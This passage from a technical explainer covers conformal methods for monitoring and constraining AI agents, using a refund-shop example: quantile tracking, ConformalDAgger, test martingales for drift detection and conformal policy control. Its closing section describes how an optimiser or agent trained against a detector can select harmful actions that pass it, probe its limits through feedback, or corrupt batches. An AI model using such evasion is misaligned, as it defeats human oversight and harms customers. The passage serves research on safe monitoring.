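Suppose that all scores lie between 0 and $B$. Above $B$ the threshold can only fall, because no action can exceed it, and below 0 it can only rise. It therefore stays within a range of length $B+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

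$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| = \frac{|q_{T+1}-q_1|}{\gamma T} \le \frac{B+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

This argument doesn't involve probability, so it holds even if someone picks the human actions to defeat the method. With $B = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$, the error rate over 1,000 actions is within 1.1 percentage points of 10%.

The bound does not apply to each moment separately, so all the errors could come while a robot is lowering a full cup. A larger step size makes the threshold follow changes faster but also swing more. The best step size depends on how fast the data are changing, so Gibbs and Candès (2022) later developed a version that tunes it as data arrive, in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*.

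*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used quantile tracking in a simulated car. The car predicted how close other vehicles would come, and switched to a cautious driving policy when the prediction and the threshold together exceeded a limit set by hand. It was tested at higher speeds than in training, and each drive ended after a collision or 40 seconds. The average drive lasted 38 seconds, compared with 19 for the fast policy alone, while the average speed fell from 35 to 24 metres per second.

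### When the teacher demonstrates only sometimes

A car soon finds out whether its prediction was right, but a robot's teacher won't demonstrate every movement. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the teacher shows the robot what to do at time $t$. ConformalDAgger changes the threshold only when a demonstration arrives:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \frac{\gamma}{p_t}(\text{err}_t - \alpha).$$

At all other times, $q_{t+1} = q_t$. If demonstrations arrive at a fifth of the steps, each update is five times as large, so the average change is the same as with a demonstration at every step. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) identifies this correction as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which statisticians use when some data are missing.

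Suppose a robot predicts where its teacher would move a sponge, and draws an interval that extends $q_t$ centimetres on either side of its own planned position. An error occurs when the teacher's position falls outside the interval. Let $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\gamma = 1$ cm. The teacher intervenes at random 20% of the time. The robot asks for help whenever $q_t$ exceeds 5 cm, and the teacher always responds.

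| Step | $q_t$ (cm) | $p_t$ | Teacher's distance from the robot's plan | Change in threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 cm | −0.1/0.2 = −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | No demonstration | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 3.0 cm | +0.9/0.2 = +4.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 1 | 3.0 cm | −0.1 |

The single error at step 3 makes the robot ask for help. If the teacher's actions then stay within the interval, the robot asks ten times in a row before the threshold falls back to 5 cm.

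The interval always contains the robot's own plan, so it can't test that plan. Widening it reduces errors without making the robot act more like the teacher. If the refund shop used this kind of threshold to approve its agent's actions, it would become more lenient just after a clerk had disagreed with the agent. ConformalDAgger avoids this problem by having the robot ask the teacher when the interval is wide.

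The random interventions are essential. If the teacher demonstrated only on request, a robot with a narrow interval would never ask for a demonstration and so would not detect that the teacher had changed.

### What the long-run average leaves out

For a constant step size and a constant probability $p$, Zhao and colleagues bound the difference between the error rate and $\alpha$ by

$$\frac{B+\gamma/p}{\gamma T}.$$

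They state this bound as if it held in every run, but their proof averages over which demonstrations arrive. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, state more precisely that the guarantee is for the *expected* error rate. In a single run, the teacher might happen to intervene mostly when the robot is right, which would make the interval too narrow. With $\alpha = 10\%$ and $p = 0.2$, such chance variation typically shifts the error rate by about 0.6 percentage points over 10,000 steps.

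The bound is also weak for short tasks. In the sponge example with $B = 10$ cm, it allows an expected error rate of up to 25% over 100 steps. Repeating the task doesn't necessarily help, because ConformalDAgger resets the threshold at the start of each episode, so the same excess can occur each time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is asymptotic, while robots usually work over finite periods.

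A method can meet its coverage target on average and still make long runs of errors. Zhao and colleagues tested their update on Amazon's share price, revealing the true price 10% of the time. In one version, the intervals contained the true price 90.3% of the time, against a target of 90%, but the longest run of errors averaged 21 time steps. A step size ten times larger shortened this to 13 but made the intervals nine times as wide.

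The guarantee further assumes that, in a given situation, the chance of a demonstration doesn't depend on whether the interval is wrong. But teachers tend to intervene when they see a mistake coming, which would overrepresent errors among the demonstrations and make the interval wider than necessary. If a teacher stopped paying attention when the task became difficult, errors would be underrepresented and the interval would be too narrow.

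Some agents either act or ask, never both. The refund agent, for example, might settle a ticket itself, with nobody checking it, or pass it to a clerk. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* proposes asking at random on a fraction $T^{-1/3}$ of $T$ rounds, which is 10% of 1,000 tickets or 1% of a million. Expected coverage then falls short of the chosen target by at most order $T^{-1/3}$. Using past tickets to choose when to ask cannot improve on this in the worst case, but it may help if the stream has a pattern the agent can exploit, as a Bayesian imitator assumes.

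### The cup and the sponge

Zhao and colleagues first tested ConformalDAgger on a simulated robot that moved a cup to its teacher's preferred place. They trained it on 10 demonstrations, then ran 15 episodes and retrained it after each. The simulated teacher intervened at random 20% of the time. In one experiment, the teacher switched to a new goal at episode 5.

Before the switch, the teacher was in control about 20% of the time, so the robot asked for little extra help. At the switch, this rose to about 60% with ConformalDAgger but only about 30% with EnsembleDAgger, an earlier method. EnsembleDAgger trains several copies of the policy and asks for help when they disagree and a separate classifier also predicts that the robot's action will differ from the teacher's. Copies trained on the same old demonstrations can all agree on the old goal. The extra demonstrations also helped ConformalDAgger's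 retrained policies match the teacher more closely.

The error rate with ConformalDAgger peaked at about 40% and then settled near 20%. With EnsembleDAgger it reached 100% before settling near 40%, but its intervals were three standard deviations of the copies' predictions and were not calibrated on the teacher's new actions.

ConformalDAgger had little or no advantage in several other tests. With an unchanged teacher, the robot asked for little help and learned about equally well under all the methods. When the robot started from an unfamiliar position, EnsembleDAgger did about as well. When the goal moved in three stages, the second stage was the only one in which the robot asked for more help with ConformalDAgger than with EnsembleDAgger. If the teacher intervened 90% of the time, the robot adapted quickly under every method. ConformalDAgger's error rate rose above its target when an unchanged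 teacher intervened 50% or 90% of the time, because a run of good predictions had made the interval too narrow.

The amount of help also depends on a limit on interval size, which the researchers tuned by hand. They chose 0.06, at which the robot asked some questions before the teacher changed, but not too many. At 0.03, the human was in control 70% to 80% of the time even in the first episode. At 0.18 or above, the robot might never ask, leaving it to rely on the random interventions. The conformal guarantee doesn't determine how wide an interval is dangerous.

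In the physical experiment, a person used a remote controller to give a robot arm 50 demonstrations of wiping a line off a whiteboard with straight strokes. During 25 further runs, the person either kept using straight strokes or switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger requested much more help when the person switched, and eventually received about 35 time steps of requested demonstrations. After retraining, it produced a clearer zigzag than EnsembleDAgger did, though Zhao and colleagues judged the final strokes by eye. LazyDAgger, another earlier method, showed a similar pattern of requests when it made them, but it didn't request help in every run and so collected less data. The software again prompted unrequested interventions at random, 20% of the time, so the experiment didn't test a teacher who chose when to step in.

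### Detecting that the teacher has changed

Quantile tracking adapts to a teacher who becomes careless as readily as to one who improves. If the clerks gradually started approving fraudulent claims, the threshold would adjust without any alert. The shop therefore also needs a way to detect the change, so that a person can decide whether the agent should copy it.

A *conformal test martingale* does this by betting against exchangeability. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets on the conformal p-value of each new observation. With random tie-breaking, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 as long as the stream is exchangeable. One simple bet multiplies the capital by

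$$1 + (0.5 - p).$$

A p-value of 0.02 increases the capital by 48%, and a p-value of 0.9 reduces it by 40%. If the p-values are uniform, the average multiplier is 1, so the capital's expected next value equals its current value. A process with this property is called a *martingale*. By Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, the chance that the capital *ever* reaches $c$ is at most $1/c$. If the shop raises an alarm at 100, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. Twelve p-values of 0.02 in a row would trigger the alarm, even though none of them would trigger an ordinary test at the 1% level.

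The delay before an alarm depends heavily on the score. Vovk and colleagues switched from white wines to red ones in a stream of wine-quality data. When the score was a random forest's prediction error, including its sign, the median delay was 70 red wines. Ignoring the sign raised this to 222. A score based on the distance to the nearest training example had a median delay of 29, but it didn't use the quality ratings. A score like that would detect new kinds of complaint but not new decisions by the clerks.

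Long quiet periods also delay alarms, because the gambler slowly loses capital and must win it back first. The *CUSUM* procedure solves this by comparing the current capital with its lowest earlier value. However, it does not limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and guarantees only that the average wait for one is at least $c$ observations. If the clerks settle 2,000 tickets a day, $c = 1{,}000{,}000$ gives an average wait of at least 500 days.

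### Separating new situations from new decisions

An ordinary conformal martingale may also raise an alarm when the clerks' decisions are unchanged but the mix of complaints is different. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, reduce such alarms by weighting the calibration examples. If complaints about televisions become three times as common in December, each old television ticket gets three times its previous weight relative to tickets whose frequency hasn't changed. With weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, the p-value becomes

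$$p = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} w_i\left[\mathbf{1}\{S_i > S_{n+1}\} + u\,\mathbf{1}\{S_i = S_{n+1}\}\right],$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The new null hypothesis is that people still respond in the same way to each situation and that the weights are correct.

A second martingale monitors only the situations. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, WATCH attributes it to a change in responses. If both raise alarms, WATCH attributes them to situations too unfamiliar for the weights to correct. This diagnosis could be wrong if the clerks' policy and the mix of complaints changed at the same time.

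In experiments on three datasets where the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed, the weighted martingales raised an alarm after an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations. A method that tracked prediction errors directly, with a comparable limit on false alarms, took 537, 603 and 803.

The theory also requires that new observations not depend on the order of earlier values, though they may depend on the values themselves. Prinster and colleagues added this condition after finding an error in earlier versions of their main theorem. A robot trajectory breaks it because each state depends on the one just before it.

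Overlapping predictions can also invalidate the guarantee. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied models that forecast 96 time steps ahead, so the outcomes used to score two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 values. In a simulation where nothing harmful changed, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. The sponge robot planned 16 actions at a time, so scoring a new plan at every step could cause the same problem. Using only forecasts that don't overlap restored the guarantee in the simulation, as long as the scoring rule stayed fixed.

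If the monitored model keeps learning, its monitor can miss a real change. In tests by Han and colleagues, an adapting model adjusted to a lasting change within 96 steps, after which its errors looked ordinary again, while the errors of a frozen copy stayed high. A shop that retrains its agent on new tickets could therefore score the current clerks' decisions with a frozen model of the original clerks.

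## A policy optimised away from a safe reference

The refund shop may want an agent that does better than its clerks. It could train the imitator further, for example by rewarding it when customers come back. Some of the resulting departures from the clerks' habits would be improvements, but others would exploit the reward, such as paying every claim in full to keep customers returning. The imitator is the *reference policy*. The shop already knows and accepts its mistakes, and has to decide how far the optimised policy may depart from it.

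Most training methods use a penalty to limit how far the new policy departs from the reference policy, such as one on the KL divergence (an average of the log likelihood ratio), and leave the user to find a suitable penalty strength by trial and error. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) instead ask the user to set a tolerable rate of bad outcomes, and use data from the reference policy to calculate how far the new policy can depart from it at that rate.

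### How an agent changes its own test data

Conformal tests compare a new example with old ones from the same source. If the shop trains an agent on past tickets and lets it act, the agent's actions come from a new source, which the old tickets helped to create. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this *feedback covariate shift*. They define it in three steps:

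1. The training data are independent pairs of inputs and outcomes from one distribution.
2. These data determine a new distribution of inputs. They may do so in any way that ignores their order.
3. A new input comes from this new distribution, and its outcome follows the same rule as before.

In the shop example, an input is a ticket together with the clerk's or agent's response, and the outcome is whether that response was a mistake. The agent may issue £400 refunds ten times as often as the clerk, but a £400 refund for a cracked phone case is a mistake whichever of them issues it.

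Fannjiang and colleagues' main example is an engineer who trains a model on measured proteins and then uses it to propose a better protein. The model's errors on the proposed protein may be very different from its errors on the measured ones, because the model was used to choose it. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that in *standard* covariate shift, by contrast, the new distribution doesn't depend on which training data were sampled. For example, television complaints may triple in December regardless of what the shop's records contain.

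### Reweighting old actions

Since the outcome rule stays the same, old data can stand in for new data if each example has the right weight. Let $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the reference policy takes action $a$ in context $x$, and $\pi_t(a \mid x)$ the probability under the optimised policy. Let the loss $\ell(x,a)$ be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Then

$$E_{\pi_t}[\ell] = E_{\pi_0}[w\,\ell], \qquad \text{where } w = \frac{\pi_t}{\pi_0}.$$

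The weight $w$ is the *likelihood ratio*. Multiplying by it replaces the reference policy's probability with the optimised policy's, so the shop can estimate the optimised policy's error rate before letting it handle any tickets.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, used such ratios to extend conformal methods to standard covariate shift, weighting the calibration examples as WATCH later did. They tested this on measurements of aerofoil noise, using intervals designed for 90% coverage. After they shifted the test data, ordinary intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time and weighted ones 90.8%. They knew the correct weights because they had created the shift. Usually someone has to estimate the weights, but an agent that assigns explicit probabilities to its actions can compute its own likelihood ratios.

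Weighting also makes the data less informative. A common rule of thumb puts the effective sample size at

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that all tickets are alike and each allows one correct response and one mistaken one. The reference policy makes mistakes on 1% of tickets and the optimised policy on 50%. A mistake has a weight of $50/1 = 50$, and a correct action has a weight of $50/99$, or about 0.505. If 1,000 reference actions include ten mistakes, those ten have as much weight as the other 990 together, and the effective sample size is about 40.

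Feedback makes the weights harder to compute because the new policy depends on the training data. Fannjiang and colleagues therefore weight each example by the policy that would have resulted if that example had swapped places with the new one. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* extends the idea to many rounds of acting and retraining. Computing the general weights requires summing the probabilities of every possible order of the data, and even 20 examples have more than two billion billion orders.

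### Why the candidate that looks safe may not be

The shop could estimate the risk of several candidate policies and deploy the most aggressive one that looks safe, but this favours candidates whose risk it has underestimated. Suppose there are 20 candidates, all of which err on 8% of tickets, and each estimate has a standard error of two percentage points. If the shop tolerates errors on at most 5% of tickets, each candidate has a 7% chance of looking safe. If the estimates are also independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one candidate looks safe. The shop would then deploy a policy that exceeds its limit.

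Weighted estimates can be badly wrong because they depend on so few examples. A sample of 100 reference actions has a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. The estimated risk of the optimised policy would then be zero, although that policy is wrong half the time.

Weighted conformal prediction doesn't solve this problem. Its guarantee covers a policy chosen without looking at the calibration results, and Prinster and colleagues note that using those results to select a policy invalidates the guarantee.

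### Clipping the likelihood ratio

Prinster and colleagues build a family of policies between the reference and the optimised one. They cap the optimised policy's probability for each action at $\beta$ times the reference's, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi_t^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) = \frac{\min\{\pi_t(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\}}{\psi}.$$

The normalising constant $\psi$ is the sum of the numerators over all actions. When $\beta$ is very small, the cap applies to every action and the result is the reference policy. When $\beta$ is large enough, the cap never applies and the result is the optimised policy.

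In the running example with $\beta = 5$, the cap cuts the probability of a mistake from 50% to 5% and leaves the probability of a correct action at 50%. These add up to 0.55, so after rescaling, the policy makes mistakes $0.05/0.55$, or about 9%, of the time. To meet a tolerance of 5%, $\beta$ must satisfy

$$\frac{0.01\beta}{0.01\beta + 0.5} \le 0.05,$$

which gives $\beta \le 2.63$.

| $\beta$ | Normalising constant $\psi$ | Share of mistakes |
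|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.51 | 2% |
| 2.63 | 0.53 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 17% |
| 50 | 1.00 | 50% |

A cap of $\beta = 5$ can raise the share of mistakes more than fivefold because of the rescaling. For any set of actions $E$ in a given context,

$$\pi_t^{(\beta)}(E) = \frac{1}{\psi}\sum_{a \in E}\min\{\pi_t(a),\, \beta\,\pi_0(a)\} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{\psi}\,\pi_0(E).$$

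The probability of a bad event can therefore grow by a factor of at most $\beta/\psi$. With $\beta = 5$, this limit is $5/0.55$, or about 9.1. The example reaches it because the cap applies to every mistake. If $\psi$ varies between contexts, its smallest value gives a limit that holds for all of them.

This bound holds even for events that nobody has seen. If the reference policy sends money to the wrong account once in a million tickets, the clipped policy does so at most about nine times in a million. Unlike this bound, the warning systems calibrated on unsafe behaviour needed examples of a failure to guarantee anything about it. However, the shop has to know or assume the reference policy's failure rate, which is hard to measure when failures are so rare.

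The factor can also compound over a long task. If each of 50 steps may multiply the probability of a bad sequence by 1.1, the sequence may become about 117 times as likely. Clipping the probability of the complete sequence avoids this, but the agent must then generate the whole sequence before acting on any of it. An agent can do this when writing a reply, but not when controlling a robot that has to see the result of each movement.

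To produce an action, the agent can use *rejection sampling*. It draws an action from the optimised policy and keeps it with probability $\min\{1, \beta\pi_0/\pi_t\}$. Otherwise, it draws again. At $\beta = 2.63$, the agent keeps every correct action and about 5% of mistakes, and needs 1.9 draws on average. When $\beta$ is small, drawing from the reference policy is more efficient.

Rejection sampling uses only the likelihood ratio, so it doesn't require knowing which actions are mistakes. For the same reason, it discards good actions that the reference policy rarely takes. If optimisation had made the agent 50 times as likely to offer a free repair, the agent would discard about 95% of those offers too, however much customers liked them.

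### Searching for the largest acceptable $\beta$

The shop doesn't know the true share of mistakes for each $\beta$, so it has to choose $\beta$ from calibration data. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss of calibration action $i$ and $B$ the largest possible loss. Prinster and colleagues accept a value of $\beta$ if

$$B\,\tilde w_{\max} + \sum_i \tilde w_i\,\ell_i \;\le\; \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is now the tolerated average loss. The $\tilde w_i$ are the weights of the calibration actions under the clipped policy, and $\tilde w_{\max}$ is the largest weight that the next action could have. Together they add up to 1. The first term assumes that the next action will have the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight. It does the same job as the added 1 in the conformal p-value.

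The search starts with a $\beta$ so small that the clipped policy equals the reference, and raises it until the condition first fails. It goes upward because a larger $\beta$ doesn't always mean a higher risk. The estimate might rise above $\alpha$ and later fall below it by chance, and a search for the largest passing value would then select a $\beta$ from that later range.

If the shop's $n$ calibration actions include $K$ mistakes, the condition in the running example becomes

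$$\frac{(K+1)\beta}{(K+1)\beta + 0.505\,(n-K)} \le 0.05.$$

With 1,000 calibration actions, the shop would expect ten mistakes but might get more or fewer:

| Mistakes among 1,000 calibration actions | Chosen $\beta$ | True share of mistakes under the clipped policy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 8.1% |
| 10 | 2.4 | 4.6% |
| 15 | 1.6 | 3.2% |

The average $\beta$ over calibration sets is almost exactly 2.63. The share of mistakes rises less than proportionally with $\beta$, so the average share stays below 5%. As with the earlier conformal guarantees, results vary between calibration sets, and nearly half of the sets lead to a rate above 5%. The adjustment is most useful when there is little data. If 100 calibration actions include no mistakes, the fully optimised policy would pass under the simple weighted estimate, but this search stops at $\beta = 2.66$, which gives a true rate of 5.05%.

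Small tolerances require a lot of data. Even if the calibration set contains no mistakes, the first term limits the factor $\beta/\psi$ to about $n\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ when the largest loss is 1. A shop with 1,000 calibration actions and a tolerance of one mistake in 1,000 could allow a factor of only about 1, so the agent would have to stay with the reference policy. A factor of 5 would require about 5,000 actions with no mistakes.

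### The guarantee and its assumptions

Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss of the policy they deploy satisfies

$$E[L_t] \;\le\; \alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon.$$

The *stability term* $\varepsilon$ bounds the average relative change in the chosen $\beta$ when one calibration example replaces another. With a stability term of 1%, a tolerance of 5% and a largest loss of 1, the average loss is at most 5.95%. In the example with 1,000 actions, turning one of the ten mistakes into a correct action raises $\beta$ by 10%, but most replacements swap one correct action for another and leave $\beta$ unchanged.

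The extra term is there because the chosen $\beta$ depends on the calibration data. An earlier method, *conformal risk control*, avoids the problem by requiring the loss to fall steadily as the user makes a setting more cautious. Prinster and colleagues drop this requirement in an extended version, but they also construct three loss functions for which that version, without further assumptions, has an average loss of 1.5 times the tolerance. They therefore assume that the loss changes smoothly with the setting, which can be hard to check. Policy control only needs the policy to change smoothly, and clipping ensures that it does. If $\beta$ rises by 10%, no action's probability changes by more than a factor of 1.1.

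The theorem also relies on several assumptions:

- **The reference policy's true risk is within the tolerance.** If no $\beta$ passes the test, the method falls back on the reference policy, so it offers no protection when that policy is itself unsafe.
- **The agent can compute how likely each policy is to take each action.** A language model can do this for a complete reply by multiplying the probabilities of its words or word fragments. A company that can use a model only through an interface that hides these probabilities would have to estimate the ratios.
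- **Someone observes the loss of every calibration action, and losses lie between 0 and $B$.** A novelty test needs no such labels. The shop may learn only months later that a refund went to a fraudster.
- **The distribution of contexts stays the same.** The weights correct for changes in the agent's behaviour, but not for changes in the complaints that customers send.
- **The policies are *mutually absolutely continuous*.** This means that any event with zero probability under one policy has zero probability under all the others. Mixing a little of the reference policy into the optimised one ensures that the optimised policy can do everything the reference can. Clipping removes anything that the reference could never do.

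The theorem uses exact weights, but the software can only approximate them. It estimates the normalising constant from samples and treats all past policies as a single mixture, which avoids summing over every possible order of the data. It also replaces the largest possible weight with the largest one in a sample, which could make the method too permissive because the sample may miss the action with the largest weight.

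### What the experiments tested

The experiment on medical questions tests the extended risk-control method without changing any policy. Prinster and colleagues took answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo had already written, split into separate factual claims. Their method chose a confidence threshold and removed the claims below it, to limit the average share of false claims among the rest. Raising the threshold can increase this share if it removes true claims, so ordinary conformal risk control doesn't apply. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the share of false claims stayed at or below every target. The extended method also kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, and often many more.

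The second experiment does control a policy. A program chose which records to learn from in three datasets, covering robot-arm movements, aerofoil noise and use of healthcare. The optimised policy favoured records for which the program's predictions were most uncertain. The researchers labelled some records infeasible under an artificial rule that the uncertain records were more likely to break. With a tolerance of 20%, the method kept violations at the target level while prediction error fell. In some cases, the controlled program ended up predicting more accurately than the uncontrolled one.

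In the third experiment, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols. An artificial scoring function imitated some of the difficulties of designing biological molecules, and many sequences were infeasible. The reference policy learned from the results of a simple evolutionary search, and later rounds trained the model towards higher scores. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80%. The method kept that share near the chosen limit. Limits above 60% gave the best results, which were slightly better than those of the uncontrolled model. Prinster and colleagues suggest that the controlled model wasted fewer trials on infeasible sequences.

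A supplementary experiment compared the method with a standard technique for optimisation under unknown constraints on a two-dimensional test problem. The method kept violations well below the 40% tolerance at all three settings tried. The standard technique exceeded the tolerance at every setting, and its solutions were no better.

These results are good evidence that the method can control risk despite its approximations, at least when violations are common and easy to observe. They are weaker evidence for a shop that tolerates one bad refund in a thousand. The loss in the policy experiments was a wasted trial, and none of the reference policies imitated people.

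### Average risk and the clerks' support

Clipping appears to restrict the policy's support, because the clipped policy gives zero probability to any action that has zero probability under the reference policy, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the reference policy were a perfect copy of the clerks, the optimised agent would therefore stay inside the clerks' support without any calibration.

A real imitator copies its demonstrations imperfectly. Language models typically give some probability to every possible sequence of words, including one that grants a £10,000 refund for a phone case. The support of such a reference policy contains everything the agent could write, so requiring the agent to stay inside it rules nothing out.

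The bound on bad events is more useful. If the imitator leaves the clerks' support on a fraction $\eta$ of tickets, the clipped policy leaves it on at most $\eta\beta/\psi$ of them. With $\eta = 0.1\%$ and $\beta/\psi = 5$, this is at most one ticket in 200. But the demonstrations alone can't establish $\eta$, by the earlier impossibility arguments.

The shop could instead ask experienced clerks whether a colleague might have taken each calibration action, and count every "no" as a loss. The method would then limit the average rate of actions that clerks consider out of character. This may be what the shop wants in practice, but it depends on the clerks' judgement and still permits some such actions. Using a novelty alarm as the loss would take less work, but an agent trained to avoid a fixed alarm may learn to do so without behaving more like a clerk.

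With ordinary losses, the method measures harm whether or not an action is novel. The limit also applies to an average over contexts, so a policy can meet it and still have a high rate of mistakes on one kind of ticket. Prinster and colleagues say their guarantee is suited to deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, and is less informative about whether a particular action is safe.

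### Recalibrating after each update

Likelihood ratios help little with controllers that always choose the same action in the same situation. If two such controllers choose different actions, each gives the other's choice zero probability, so reweighting one controller's data can't make it represent the other's. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, handle this case by collecting new data after each update and limiting how much the next update can change the results. They describe conformal policy control as "adjacent in spirit" to their own work.

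Some controllers use an imperfect model of how a system moves. One kind relies on a *control barrier function*, which is positive where the system is safe, such as outside an obstacle. The controller allows only actions that, according to the model, keep this function from falling too fast, with a safety margin $r$ for the model's errors. Engineers can set this margin using a conformal threshold on the errors seen in past runs. But the new margin changes how the controller acts, so the system goes to new places, where the model's errors may be larger.

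Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example in which a larger margin causes failures. The model has the effect of the controls backwards, but the original controller happens to push the system away from danger, so every run is safe. Engineers measure the model's errors on these runs and add the corresponding margin. The new controller then steers harder in the direction that is safe according to the model but actually dangerous, and every run fails.

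To avoid this, they add an allowance for the change in the controller. Let $r_j$ be the current margin and $q_j$ the conformal threshold computed from runs with it. The next margin must satisfy

$$r_{j+1} \;\ge\; q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|,$$

where $\kappa$ limits how fast the model's worst error during a run can grow as the margin changes. If the current margin is 2, the threshold is 1.5 and $\kappa = 0.3$, the smallest valid new margin is about 1.62. Using 1.5 would ignore the possibility that the new controller meets larger errors than the old one did.

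The guarantee applies to the particular calibration set used. With a confidence chosen in advance, the next controller keeps the system safe in at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of runs. This requires known limits on how sharply the system, the model and the controller respond to changes. The theoretical value of $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the length of a run, so the allowance may be far too cautious for long tasks.

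In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used 200 calibration runs per update and aimed for the margin to cover the model's errors in at least 90% of runs. It did so in 99.8% of runs with the allowance, 87.2% when they recalibrated without it, and 66.8% when they calibrated only once. Every run stayed safe under all three methods, including the two that missed the 90% target.

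## Adversaries that adapt to the detector

A controller with a new safety margin encounters new data by accident, but the refund shop may also face people or processes that gain by evading its detector. A customer could word a complaint so that an unjustified refund looks routine. A dishonest clerk could slip fraudulent refunds into the tickets that the shop uses as demonstrations. The shop could also create this pressure unintentionally, by training its agent to please customers while blocking whatever the detector flags. The agent would then get the most reward from harmful actions that the detector misses.

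### Selecting actions because they pass

Suppose the shop's reference policy imitates the clerks, and harmful refunds that pass the test make up 1 in 10,000 of its proposals. The shop can live with that. It then adds an optimiser that draws 1,000 candidate refunds for each ticket, discards those that trigger an alarm, and sends the one that should please the customer most. If harmful refunds please customers most, the optimiser sends one whenever it finds one. The chance of this is

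$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

| Candidates per ticket | Chance of sending a harmful refund |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

The false-alarm guarantee for clerks still holds, because the clerks and the calibration set haven't changed. But the refund the optimiser sends is not a new draw from the clerks' distribution. At $\alpha = 5\%$, its p-value is above 0.05 because the optimiser discarded every candidate with a p-value of 0.05 or less. The alarm rate among the refunds it sends is therefore zero, even if all of them are harmful.

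A stricter threshold may not help much. Suppose the harmful refunds that pass have p-values spread evenly between 0.05 and 1. Raising $\alpha$ to 10% catches one in 19 of them, which lowers the harmful rate from 9.5% to 9.0% but doubles the false alarms. Drawing fewer candidates works better. Choosing among 1,000 draws makes any action at most 1,000 times as likely, so the likelihood-ratio bound from the previous section would have limited the harmful rate to 10%. An optimiser that retrains the agent has no such built-in limit, and could make a one-in-10,000 action the agent's usual response.

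### Repeated attempts with feedback

An optimiser that learns nothing between tickets sends a harmful refund on about 190 of 2,000 tickets a day. If it can learn which refunds passed and pleased the customer, it needs about ten tickets on average to find a harmful one that works, and can then use it on every similar ticket. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues point out in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) that anyone who finds a single error in a classifier can repeat it. An ordinary conformal test with a fixed calibration set doesn't prevent this, because it gives every copy of a refund the same p-value.

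Customers can also learn from feedback. A detector might pass refunds for a certain complaint up to some limit below £1,000. A customer who learns after each claim whether it passed can then find the limit to within £1 in ten claims, by halving the possible range each time.

More detailed feedback makes attacks stronger. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, studied language models that classify network traffic as normal or as some type of attack. A conformal method turns each classification into a set of labels, and its *coverage* is the share of cases in which the set contains the correct label. Li calibrated the method on traffic with random tampering. Coverage stayed close to its target when attackers prepared their changes on a substitute model, but fell by up to 19 percentage points when they could query the real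 model's score after every change. An agent trained against a monitor's score resembles the stronger attackers, since each training step can use that score.

### Altering a few examples in a batch

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sets one alarm threshold for a whole batch, so changing a few examples can affect the decisions about all the others. Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, measured how much damage this can do. Their adversary sees the p-values before the procedure runs, knows which examples are ordinary, and can alter a small number of them.

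The test used conformal p-values for card payments, in batches of 900 genuine transactions and 100 frauds. The procedure was supposed to keep the expected share of alarms that were false below 10%.

| Transactions altered, out of 1,000 | False share of alarms before | False share of alarms after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 5 | 8% | 17% |
| 10 | 9% | 23% |
| 20 | 9% | 31% |

Altering 20 examples raised the average number of alarms from 58 to 89. The increase was larger than 20 because the altered examples also loosened the threshold for the rest of the batch.

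The procedure is more resistant to tampering when novelties are easy to recognise. In simulations with 1,000 tests, altering one p-value raised the share of alarms that were false from 9% to 14% when novel scores averaged two standard deviations above ordinary ones. The share rose to 75% when the gap was one standard deviation, and to 99% when there was no gap. Without a gap, the procedure usually raises no alarms, so one planted false alarm makes the share 100%.

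This adversary knows more than most real ones would, but Chen and colleagues argue that an adversary who can't tell ordinary examples from novel ones would do nearly as well when most examples are ordinary. The attack wastes reviewers' time and could also hide real frauds among false alarms.

### Corrupted demonstrations
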